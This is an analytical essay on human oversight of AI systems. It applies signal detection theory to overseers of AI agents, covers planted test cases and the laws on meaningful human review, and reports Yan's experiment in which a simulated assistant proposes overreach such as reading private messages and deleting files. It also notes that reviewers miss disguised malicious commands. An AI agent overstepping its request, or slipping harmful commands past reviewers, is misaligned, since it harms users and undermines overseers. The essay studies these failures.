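Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to explain why people miss rare targets, turns *H* and *F* into separate measures of ability and willingness. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

The theory assumes that each request gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions from good requests form a bell curve. Those from bad requests form a second curve of the same width, further towards the suspicious end. The overseer refuses any request whose impression passes a certain cutoff. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and the criterion, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between them to the cutoff:

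*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. A *d′* of zero means the overseer cannot tell good requests from bad ones. She leans towards approval if *c* is positive and towards refusal if it is negative.

In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, *H* was 13.6 per cent. We can estimate *F* as 3 per cent, the share of prompts that Claude Code's users refuse in ordinary work. Then *z*(*H*) is about −1.10 and *z*(*F*) about −1.88, which gives a *d′* of about 0.78 and a *c* of about 1.49. Someone with this sensitivity who saw one good and one bad command side by side would pick out the bad one about 71 per cent of the time. If she had no bias towards approving or refusing, she would refuse about 65 per cent of bad commands,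 but also 35 per cent of good ones.

The 3 per cent is only a stand-in for the testers' *F*, because Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. It comes from customers working on their own projects, whereas the testers were paid to work in an artificial environment. Some of the commands the customers refused may also have been bad. The testers' *d′* would be about 1.23 if their real *F* was 1 per cent, and about 0.46 if it was 6 per cent.

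The calculation also gives a single *d′* for 1,053 people. If about 14 per cent of the testers read every prompt perfectly and the rest read nothing, *H* would be about the same, but a *d′* of 0.78 would not describe any of them.

Anthropic's figure for its automated check has the same gap. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the trial, but one that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent, so we would also need to know how many harmless commands it blocked.

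A high criterion can be sensible. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common bad cases are and how much good or harm each outcome does. With the figures above, the overseer refuses when the evidence is at least 3.2 times as likely to come from a bad request as from a good one. That would be the best policy if one request in 1,000 were bad and approving a bad request did about 310 times as much harm as refusing a good one.

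### Two explanations for the same fall

As sessions in Anthropic's trial grew longer, *H* fell from about 17 to about 5 per cent. We do not know how *F* changed, so we cannot tell what this fall implies about the testers.

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if *F* stayed the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, if *F* fell as well | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

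If *F* stayed at 3 per cent, the testers lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. They were refusing a harmless command almost as often as a dangerous one. If *F* fell to about 0.5 per cent, they could tell the two apart as well as before but had become less willing to refuse any command.

Only the fall in both rates would be a change in willingness alone. When *F* stays at 3 per cent, the criterion also rises, so testers have lost some willingness as well as ability. If they had lost only ability, *F* would have risen to about 12 per cent, because testers with an unchanged criterion would have refused more harmless commands by mistake.

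Even if Anthropic published *F* for each stage of the session, those figures would not show why the testers changed. Sensitivity may fall because people are tired, their minds wander or they stop opening the evidence. The criterion may rise because they have come to expect safe commands, want to finish or fear what will happen if they refuse.

### Changing only the cost of refusing

An experiment could show whether overseers hold back from refusing because refusing is difficult. The council would collect old claims whose correct outcomes it has established through slow, independent review. It would then randomly assign clerks to two groups. Both groups would judge the same claims on the same screens, with the same time for each claim, but one group could refuse with a click, while the other would have to write a justification and get a supervisor's signature.

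Suppose the clerks who can refuse with a click refuse 70 per cent of the bad claims and 10 per cent of the good ones, while those who need a signature refuse 45 per cent and 3 per cent. Sensitivity is about 1.8 in both groups, but the criterion rises from about 0.4 to 1.0. Because the groups differed only in how much effort refusing took, the council could conclude that the signature requirement led clerks to approve claims they would otherwise have refused.

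Making refusal harder could also reduce sensitivity, because a clerk who knows she won't go to the trouble of refusing has little reason to read closely. The council could partly separate the two effects by asking each clerk, in confidence and with no consequences, whether she thought each claim was sound. If she privately marks a claim as bad but officially approves it, she saw the problem, and the difficulty of refusing probably stopped her. With further groups, the council could vary the time allowed or the share of bad claims, one at a time.

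Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this kind of design on AI overseers. Five language models judged 19 sets of restaurant recommendations, each in a correct and an incorrect version. The researchers kept the recommendations and the evidence the same, and varied how elaborately the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work and whether labels linked each piece of evidence to a restaurant. The overseers caught at least 99 per cent of the errors on average, however detailed the claims were, but some rejected more of the correct recommendations when the claims were more detailed. The most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58 per cent of them with no such claims and 96 per cent with the most detailed ones.

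The evidence exposing each error was on the screen, so we can infer little from the result about hidden errors, and people may react differently. But counting only the errors caught would not have revealed the change.

These measures also assume that a refusal has an effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection and distinguishes it from intervention, which requires the power and resources to stop or change what the system does. A council can test whether its refusals have an effect by refusing a few harmless payments and checking whether the money is paid another way.

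### Planted test cases

Bad requests may be so rare in ordinary work that an auditor would wait years to measure *H*. The auditor can instead use planted test cases, which are known errors inserted among real requests, but blocked from taking effect, to see whether the overseer catches them. The council's auditor might invent a claimant, change the bank account on the claim the day before payment, and add the claim to Marta's queue. The software would record her answer and stop any payment.

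The auditor should also ask why the person refused. Chen and colleagues checked whether their overseers named the requirement that the recommendation violated, because an overseer who is suspicious of everything will catch planted errors by accident. The auditor also needs a sample of sound claims to estimate *F*.

A reviewer can get a perfect score on a small test and still have a substantial miss rate. Suppose Marta catches all of 20 planted cases. If her true miss rate is *m*, the probability of this is (1 − *m*)²⁰, which is 5 per cent when *m* is about 14 per cent. Her perfect score is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, she would have to catch 299 in a row. If one of the 100 claims she handles each day is planted, that would take more than a working year.

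The auditor could plant forgeries more often, but a clerk who meets one every hour may be more alert than usual, because people look less carefully when targets are rare. In the browser game, about 34 per cent of commands were threats, and players, who knew to look for them, missed a third of them. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command without warning, and 86 per cent missed it. The two groups saw different commands in different settings, so rarity and warning may explain only part of the gap.

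Testing many people once gives a good estimate for the group. With 1,053 testers, the sampling error in Anthropic's figure of 13.6 per cent is only about two percentage points either way. But a single test shows almost nothing about any one tester, since someone who refuses one dangerous command could still miss most others.

Results also depend on which errors the auditor plants. Players of the game missed 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive commands but 64.7 per cent of the instances of one innocent-looking command that ran a malicious script. An organisation can therefore make its overseers look excellent by planting easy errors. People also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Players split almost evenly over a command to read a settings file that contains passwords on some developers' computers and nothing sensitive on others'.

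*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such tests with checklists, on which an auditor might record that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can complete one without having effective oversight. Tests need expertise and money, may not apply to another workplace, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. For a requirement such as fairness, there may be no agreed answer to test against. It seems sensible to use checklists to find problems such as broken stop buttons, and to add tests where a wrong approval could do serious harm.

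### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Assessing people who take advice also requires two measures, the share of good advice they follow and the share of bad advice they reject. Suppose an AI adviser answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 per cent of the time. Ann accepts all of its advice. Ben accepts 95 per cent of its good advice and rejects 45 per cent of its bad advice. Both get the right answer 90 per cent of the time, but only Ben would give any protection if the adviser began to fail.

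*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on human–AI interaction. Studies often measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, but neither shows whether the system's design has changed how much evidence people require. In the experiment reported by Futurism, people followed 92.7 per cent of correct advice and rejected 20.2 per cent of wrong advice. Treating rejection as refusal gives a *d′* of about 0.6 and a *c* of about 1.1, which means people could somewhat distinguish correct from wrong advice but leaned strongly towards accepting both.

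A stricter version uses only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI. Researchers count how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were right kept their own answer when the AI was wrong. This excludes people who would have given the AI's answer anyway. But it requires participants to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which may change how they treat it.

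Many studies provide only half of the pair, as Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice did by filtering out harmful replies.

Questions about a marriage or a career may have no correct answer. Researchers can still test whether people respond to reasons by giving two groups the same recommendation, with a relevant justification for one group and an irrelevant one for the other. If both groups follow it equally often, the reasons probably don't persuade them.

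None of this shows whether people wanted an AI adviser in the first place. To find out, a health service could offer a random half of its chatbot's users a free appointment with a nurse. If many of them then stopped asking the chatbot, the lack of an acceptable alternative would explain much of its use.

### The ethics of testing and watching overseers

Planted cases deceive people at work, and monitoring can itself put pressure on them. The main argument for accepting both is that other people depend on the overseers. If the council might wrongly withhold a family's benefits, the family has a strong interest in knowing whether the clerk who approves that decision would notice the mistake.

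The council can limit the deception by telling clerks that it plants cases and what it does with the results, without telling them which claims are false. Clerks may then be more careful than usual, so the results will describe a workforce that knows about the tests, which is a fair description if the testing is permanent. The council should not rely too heavily on clerks' agreement to the testing, because a clerk who objects to monitoring may have to give up her job, whereas a paid tester can easily leave a study.

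The tests must also not harm anyone else. Even if the false payment is blocked, a planted forgery bearing a real person's name could lead to a fraud investigation, and planted cases could make real claimants wait longer.

The greatest danger to the clerks is that managers will use the results to punish them. Hsu and colleagues say that such measurements need labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse. Disciplining clerks each month for any missed error would also punish many good clerks and spare some poor ones. With five planted cases a month, a good clerk who misses 10 per cent of errors has a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one, while a poor clerk who misses 30 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of catching all five.

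It would also distort the clerks' decisions. If the council penalises them only for missing planted cases, they can protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, and people owed money will wait for it. A clerk who knows her manager sees her refusal rate may instead approve claims she doubts. The council can reduce both pressures by reporting results for whole teams and keeping individual records from line managers.

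Team results can also protect the clerks. If nearly all of them miss the planted forgeries when they have eight seconds per claim but catch them when they have two minutes, the quota is at fault, and the clerks can show that evidence to anyone who blames them.

Deliberately giving people bad advice as a test is harder to justify. A company must not tell a real user with chest pain to stay at home just to find out whether he would object, because it cannot block what he does next. Researchers therefore mostly use invented patients to study whether people reject bad medical advice, which is safer but leaves it uncertain what frightened people would do.

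## What the law accepts as free consent and as real human review

Courts and regulators have contracts, logs and each side's account of what happened, but seldom planted test cases or experiments. They need rules for deciding when a click counts as consent and when a person's signature means a human made the decision.

In a hypothetical case, Lena, a recruiter at a delivery company, has four hours to choose a supervisor from 300 applicants. An AI system scores the applications and gives her a ranked list. She opens the top application, sees nothing wrong with it and offers that person the job. The software then rejects everyone else, including Omar, who ranked twelfth. When Omar applied, he had to tick a box agreeing to "automated assessment". The case may raise two legal questions, whether Omar's consent to the scoring was free and whether Lena's approval of the result was real human review.

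### Consent without detriment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. Its preamble adds that consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice, or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. This standard is broader than a ban on coercion. Nobody threatened Omar, but if he had refused to tick the box, he could not have applied for the job.

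The preamble also says that consent should not be a valid basis for using someone's data when there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the other party is a public authority. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, extends this to employers in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*. It considers workers unlikely to feel able to refuse their employer, and accepts their consent only in exceptional cases. In its example of such a case, a film crew wants to record part of an office, and the employer gives anyone who objects an equivalent desk elsewhere. For Omar, the equivalent would be having a person read his application, with the same chance of success.

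Under the GDPR, organisations may not hide a request for consent among other terms, and they must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. If a company makes a contract conditional on consent to data processing that the contract does not require, this is a strong sign that the consent is not free. The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to Meta in 2023. It held that a company's dominant position does not by itself invalidate its users' consent, but users must be able to refuse unnecessary processing without giving up the service. The company may have to offer them an equivalent version without that processing, for an appropriate fee if necessary. The Court was in effect asking for an acceptable alternative, though some users may be unable to afford a fee that others barely notice.

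The standard for free consent is demanding, but companies can often avoid it because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Another is the organisation's own legitimate interests. Lena's employer would probably rely on a ground other than consent, and then it would not matter whether Omar ticked the box freely.

The GDPR also governs consent to the use of data, which differs from consent to act on advice. If Daniel, the uninsured man with chest pain, lived in the EU, a chatbot company would usually need his explicit consent to process what he wrote about his health. The GDPR's consent rules would not cover whether he freely decided to stay at home because of the chatbot's answer.

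### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act comes closer to that decision. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company need not have intended the harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way.

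Marta's debt adviser could fall under the ban if it hid a cheaper option to earn a commission and the loan ruined her. The companion apps that discouraged users from leaving would be harder to prosecute, because another minute of conversation is not significant harm. A regulator would have a better case against an app that kept a lonely user awake night after night.

The harm requirement leaves much manipulation lawful, because Article 5 targets dangerous products and does not guarantee that every decision is free. A ban on all influence that exploits a person's reasoning would also cover much ordinary advertising.

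Lena's ranked list does not break this rule merely because she relies on it. A supplier that invented a "verified by experts" label to stop recruiters from reading further would be using deception, and the Act also counts harm to people who were not themselves deceived. But a regulator would have to show that the label changed Lena's decision and that losing this job significantly harmed Omar.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

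Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

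Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In their 2018 guidelines, European regulators required human oversight to be more than a token gesture for a decision to fall outside the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Otherwise, Lena's employer could escape Article 22 by having her press a button. Lena may have the authority, but she did not consider any of Omar's data.

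The Court of Justice took a different approach in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

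The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it could not give, while SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have no duty to her under this rule. By the same reasoning, if Lena's company drew strongly on an outside supplier's ranking of Omar, the supplier may have made an automated decision about him, even though Lena approved the hire.

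The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly". Lena's rate of agreement with the list would not settle whether the threshold was met, just as a clerk's approval rate does not show how carefully the clerk reads.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK version of the GDPR. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The government can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

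Before the 2025 Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, had described such involvement in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*. It expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They must not routinely apply the recommendation, and they need enough authority and competence to go against it. Lena's decision to hire the top candidate might meet this standard, since she reviewed that person's file. Her rejection of Omar would not, because all she knew about him was his place on the list.

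A finding that the rejection was solely automated would help Omar less than it would have before the 2025 Act. The Act allows such decisions in most cases but limits them more strictly when they use sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell Omar about the decision and let him respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

### Overseers under the AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,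 authority and support.

These duties do not yet apply to Lena's employer. An amending law of July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to recruitment systems.

Even after that date, Lena may be able to accept the top name without her employer breaking either article. The articles require a system that a person could oversee and a person able to oversee it, but they do not require her to open Omar's file or spend any particular time on it. Her employer could buy a well-designed system, send her on a course, authorize her in writing to reject any ranking, and then give her four hours to review 300 applications.

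Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, reach a similar conclusion about fairness. They note that Article 14's stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with no mention of human autonomy, which earlier EU ethics guidelines had stressed. They argue that the Act gives too little detail on how an organisation should arrange oversight and none on how long it should last. They also warn that explanations can make overseers rely on a system too much. They still think a person can bring something a system lacks. In their example, a teacher learns that a student who keeps failing is caring for siblings, and extends the deadlines. Lena could make a similar allowance for Omar only if she knew why his application had a two-year gap.

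The most direct official criticism of such rules comes from *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data. The paper lists assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of overseers. One is that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it. The paper's example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the rating.

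Another false assumption is that overseers have the authority to decide. When the British exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS adds that people who can override a system may still hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

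Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the paper calls for a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should build its safeguards as if the system were acting alone. The full version, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), also asks organisations to give overseers fair working conditions and enough time, and not to use them as scapegoats when the system fails. But the EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, so Omar could not sue on the ground that Lena's employer ignored the paper.

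### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado has turned a similar presumption into a legal rule. The state's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act of May 2026 replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The new act covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. The consumers it protects expressly include job applicants who live in the state.

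Colorado's AI law has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The law exempts tools that only summarise, organise or translate information for a person, but not tools whose scores or rankings affect the outcome.

The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main ones. They presume that a rank, score, classification or recommendation materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision-making. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding:

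- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct that review;
- had the expertise to do it.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

The rules include an example similar to Lena's. A hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because he saw the scores, but he can probably rebut it with evidence of his own review. He cannot rebut it if he hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

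Lena did look at one file, the top candidate's. Her employer could argue that this was an independent review, but she could learn from it only that the first candidate was acceptable, not whether Omar was better. She could not have compared everyone properly either, since four hours for 300 applications is 48 seconds each. If she had spent those hours on the first 20 files, she would have had 12 minutes for each, and the employer could show a real comparison among those 20. But she would still have left the other 280 applications unopened because of their place on the list. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that, under the rules, a tool may also materially influence a decision by filtering or narrowing what the decision-maker considers.

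If the presumption is not rebutted, the Act covers the tool and the employer has duties to the applicants, but this does not make Lena's decision unlawful. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting Omar, it must explain the tool's role. If he asks for a human review, it must confirm his request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist the reviewer. The ban on AI assistance should reduce anchoring, although a reviewer who knows that the company has already hired someone else has another reason to leave the decision alone.

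Omar may not get that review. The Act requires one only as far as it is commercially reasonable, which depends on factors such as the possible harm to him, the cost and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes an August draft of the regulations that required the reviewer to have actual authority to change the decision and, where feasible, to be independent. The department later revised its standards for reviewers.

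### The case for and against the presumption

In October, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that several draft rules went beyond the statute, and urged the department to narrow the presumption. The Act covers an output only if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, but the presumption applies as soon as somebody sees the output, so a manager who glances at a score and ignores it must produce records to prove that she did.

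The best reply is that the employer can easily record how long Lena spent on the list and whether she opened Omar's file, while Omar has no way to find out. It is also reasonable to presume that a score influenced someone who saw it, given how often physicians abandoned correct answers after seeing a wrong recommendation. An employer that loses the argument only has to tell people about the tool and consider reviewing its decisions.

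The rule about inconsistent decisions is less well judged. If Lena's company passes over the top candidate in five hires out of a hundred, this shows that its recruiters sometimes disagree with the list, but not that anyone considered Omar. A company could improve its evidence by asking recruiters to pick the second name now and then. A careful recruiter who agrees with a good list would have fewer disagreements to show, though she could still rely on her notes.

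The presumption could also lead a company to hide scores until its recruiters have made up their minds, because it applies to output that the employer reviews before or during the decision. This would help if the recruiters had really read the applications, but it would achieve little if the system had already removed most of them.

The Colorado Department of Law opened the rulemaking in August with its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which proposed two versions of the standard. The law blog Byte Back (2026) compared them. Both presumed influence and let companies rebut the presumption, but one set a lower threshold. In October the department chose a standard closer to California's and kept the presumption, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026).

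### Whether Colorado can enforce its rules

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but in early December 2026 the rules were not yet final. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion on the rules, and the state had to file and publish them. They become final 20 days after publication.

A federal court order also delays enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 law, and the federal government joined the suit. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that both sides asked for the delay. The attorney general cannot begin enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.

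The legislature has since replaced that law. Under the agreement, xAI must make its request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under the 2024 law or any replacement, according to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). If the period began on 19 November, it ends on 17 December. Moore & Van Allen read the order as covering the new Act and note that xAI might not make the request. It is unclear from the reports when the hold would end in that case.

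Even without the hold, Omar could not sue under the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. The department has said it will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considers too vague for businesses to rely on. Lena's hurried work that afternoon was probably neither egregious nor intentional, so this focus is unlikely to help Omar.

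### California's rules for hiring, firing and insurance

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only if a business uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. This test resembles Colorado's but has no presumption that the output mattered.

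Lena would probably fail the second part in Omar's case. Her employer would then have to offer applicants a way to opt out, or an appeal to someone who could overturn the decision. But an exception covers tools that a business uses solely to assess how well applicants would perform, if the tools work for that purpose and do not discriminate unlawfully. If the ranking tool meets those conditions, Omar gets neither the opt-out nor the appeal.

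A second Californian law, SB 947 or the No Robo Bosses Act, applies once someone has the job. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that the law bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system's output. If employers rely primarily on that output, a human reviewer must corroborate it with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

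SB 947 does not cover hiring, so it would not help Omar. But suppose Lena later receives a list of drivers ranked by productivity and wants to dismiss the one at the bottom. She could not just click "confirm" and would have to find support for the low score outside the system. She might talk to the supervisor, who might tell her that the driver's van had been out of service for a week.

SmarterArticles doubts that this changes much, noting that when reports in 2019 said software had generated dismissals at a Baltimore warehouse, Amazon responded that supervisors could override the process. But SB 947 goes further than a right to override. On that account, a dismissal at Amazon could go ahead if the supervisor did nothing, whereas under SB 947 an employer that relies primarily on the system cannot act until the reviewer has found supporting evidence. The word "primarily" weakens the rule,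 since an employer can say that the score was one factor among several. The Act also gives workers no right to sue and caps penalties at $500 per violation.

California has a stricter rule about who decides in health insurance. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to review requests for treatment, but not to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that. The AI tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about a group.

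An insurer subject to this law could not cut off a patient's rehabilitation just because a tool had compared her with six million others. But the law sets no minimum time for the physician's review. If a doctor signs a denial in a second or two, a regulator would have to argue that he did not really make the decision. The insurer would reply, as Cigna does in its own case, that he had the relevant facts in front of him. A similar law for hiring would allow Omar to be rejected only if a qualified recruiter made that decision based on Omar's own record. Lena's employer would break it, because nobody made a decision about Omar apart from the system.

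### The missing protection for those who refuse

None of these laws fully asks all four questions about whether a yes is free.

| Rule | Whose yes? | Could they refuse? | What would refusing cost? | Did they consider it? | Was their judgement their own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR consent | Omar's | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Any user's | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Lena's | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
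| UK involvement test | Lena's | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Lena's | Yes | No | Only whether she is able to | Partly |
| Colorado's rules | Lena's | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 947 | The reviewer's | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| California's insurance law | The physician's | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Under the GDPR, whether Omar freely consents to a company using his data depends partly on what he would lose by refusing. California's privacy regulations similarly forbid companies to retaliate against people who exercise their rights. None of the tests of human review in the table covers what Lena would lose by disagreeing with the ranking. Suppose her employer expects recruiters to agree with it 95 per cent of the time, and cuts the bonus of anyone who falls short. She may still have full authority under her contract to reject any candidate, time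 to read every file and the expertise to judge it. Her employer could offer these facts as evidence of human review in Colorado, even though she would lose money if she disagreed too often.

A regulator could argue that a reviewer who loses a bonus for using her authority does not really have that authority. That reading is sensible, but the word "authority" does not require it, and an employer could answer that Lena was always free to choose someone else. SB 947 also bans retaliation, but SmarterArticles describes no protection for a reviewer who refuses to corroborate a dismissal her manager wants.

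EU law already protects people in a comparable position. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer to check that they comply with the GDPR, and Article 38 forbids them to dismiss or penalise the officer for performing those tasks. They can still dismiss the officer for other reasons, such as theft. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but gives them no such protection. It does extend the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, so Lena would be better protected if she reported her employer's system to a regulator than if she overruled it.

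## Arrangements that make refusal possible and considered

Lena's employer could stop cutting her bonus without waiting for a law to require it. It could also give her more time, better information and regular practice. But a remedy for one pressure may do nothing about another. Protecting Marta from dismissal won't help if she has stopped reading the claims. If she is afraid to act on what she reads, she will still be afraid with a clearer screen.

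Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that oversight degrades the overseer, list about two dozen remedies. They draw most of them from earlier research on automation and do not test any. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, where researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law discussed what overseers need. The paper lists conditions such as enough time and resources and clear duties, but it doesn't test ways of meeting them either.

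### Fewer requests, and clearer ones

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. On the clearest screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, 300 prompts would take hours, but 20 would take about eleven minutes.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting in advance what an agent may do without approval, and grouping related actions so that the user reviews one finished piece of work instead of forty commands. Grouping can also reveal a problem that no single step shows, such as raw invoices being sent to an auditor who should get only the totals. In their version, however, the agent does the work before the user reviews it, which suits edits the user can undo but not payments or emails.

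Making fewer requests helps only if people look harder at those that remain, or if the rules that replace the rest are good. A recent experiment casts doubt on both conditions.

### Yan's experiment with rules written in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's request, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

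One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model had sorted the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set standing permissions, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

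| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| A model sorts the actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but this difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time, because participants had to write them first. Most necessary actions went ahead in every group.

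Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, participants had to decide on 199 of the group's 245 cases of overreach, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so participants had individually approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that the assistant carried out.

The clearest example is private information, where choosing "never" would have stopped all the overreach without blocking anything necessary, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Participants could not have known this when they wrote the rule, so keeping the decision open was reasonable, but it left them with the same decisions they would have faced without a rule.

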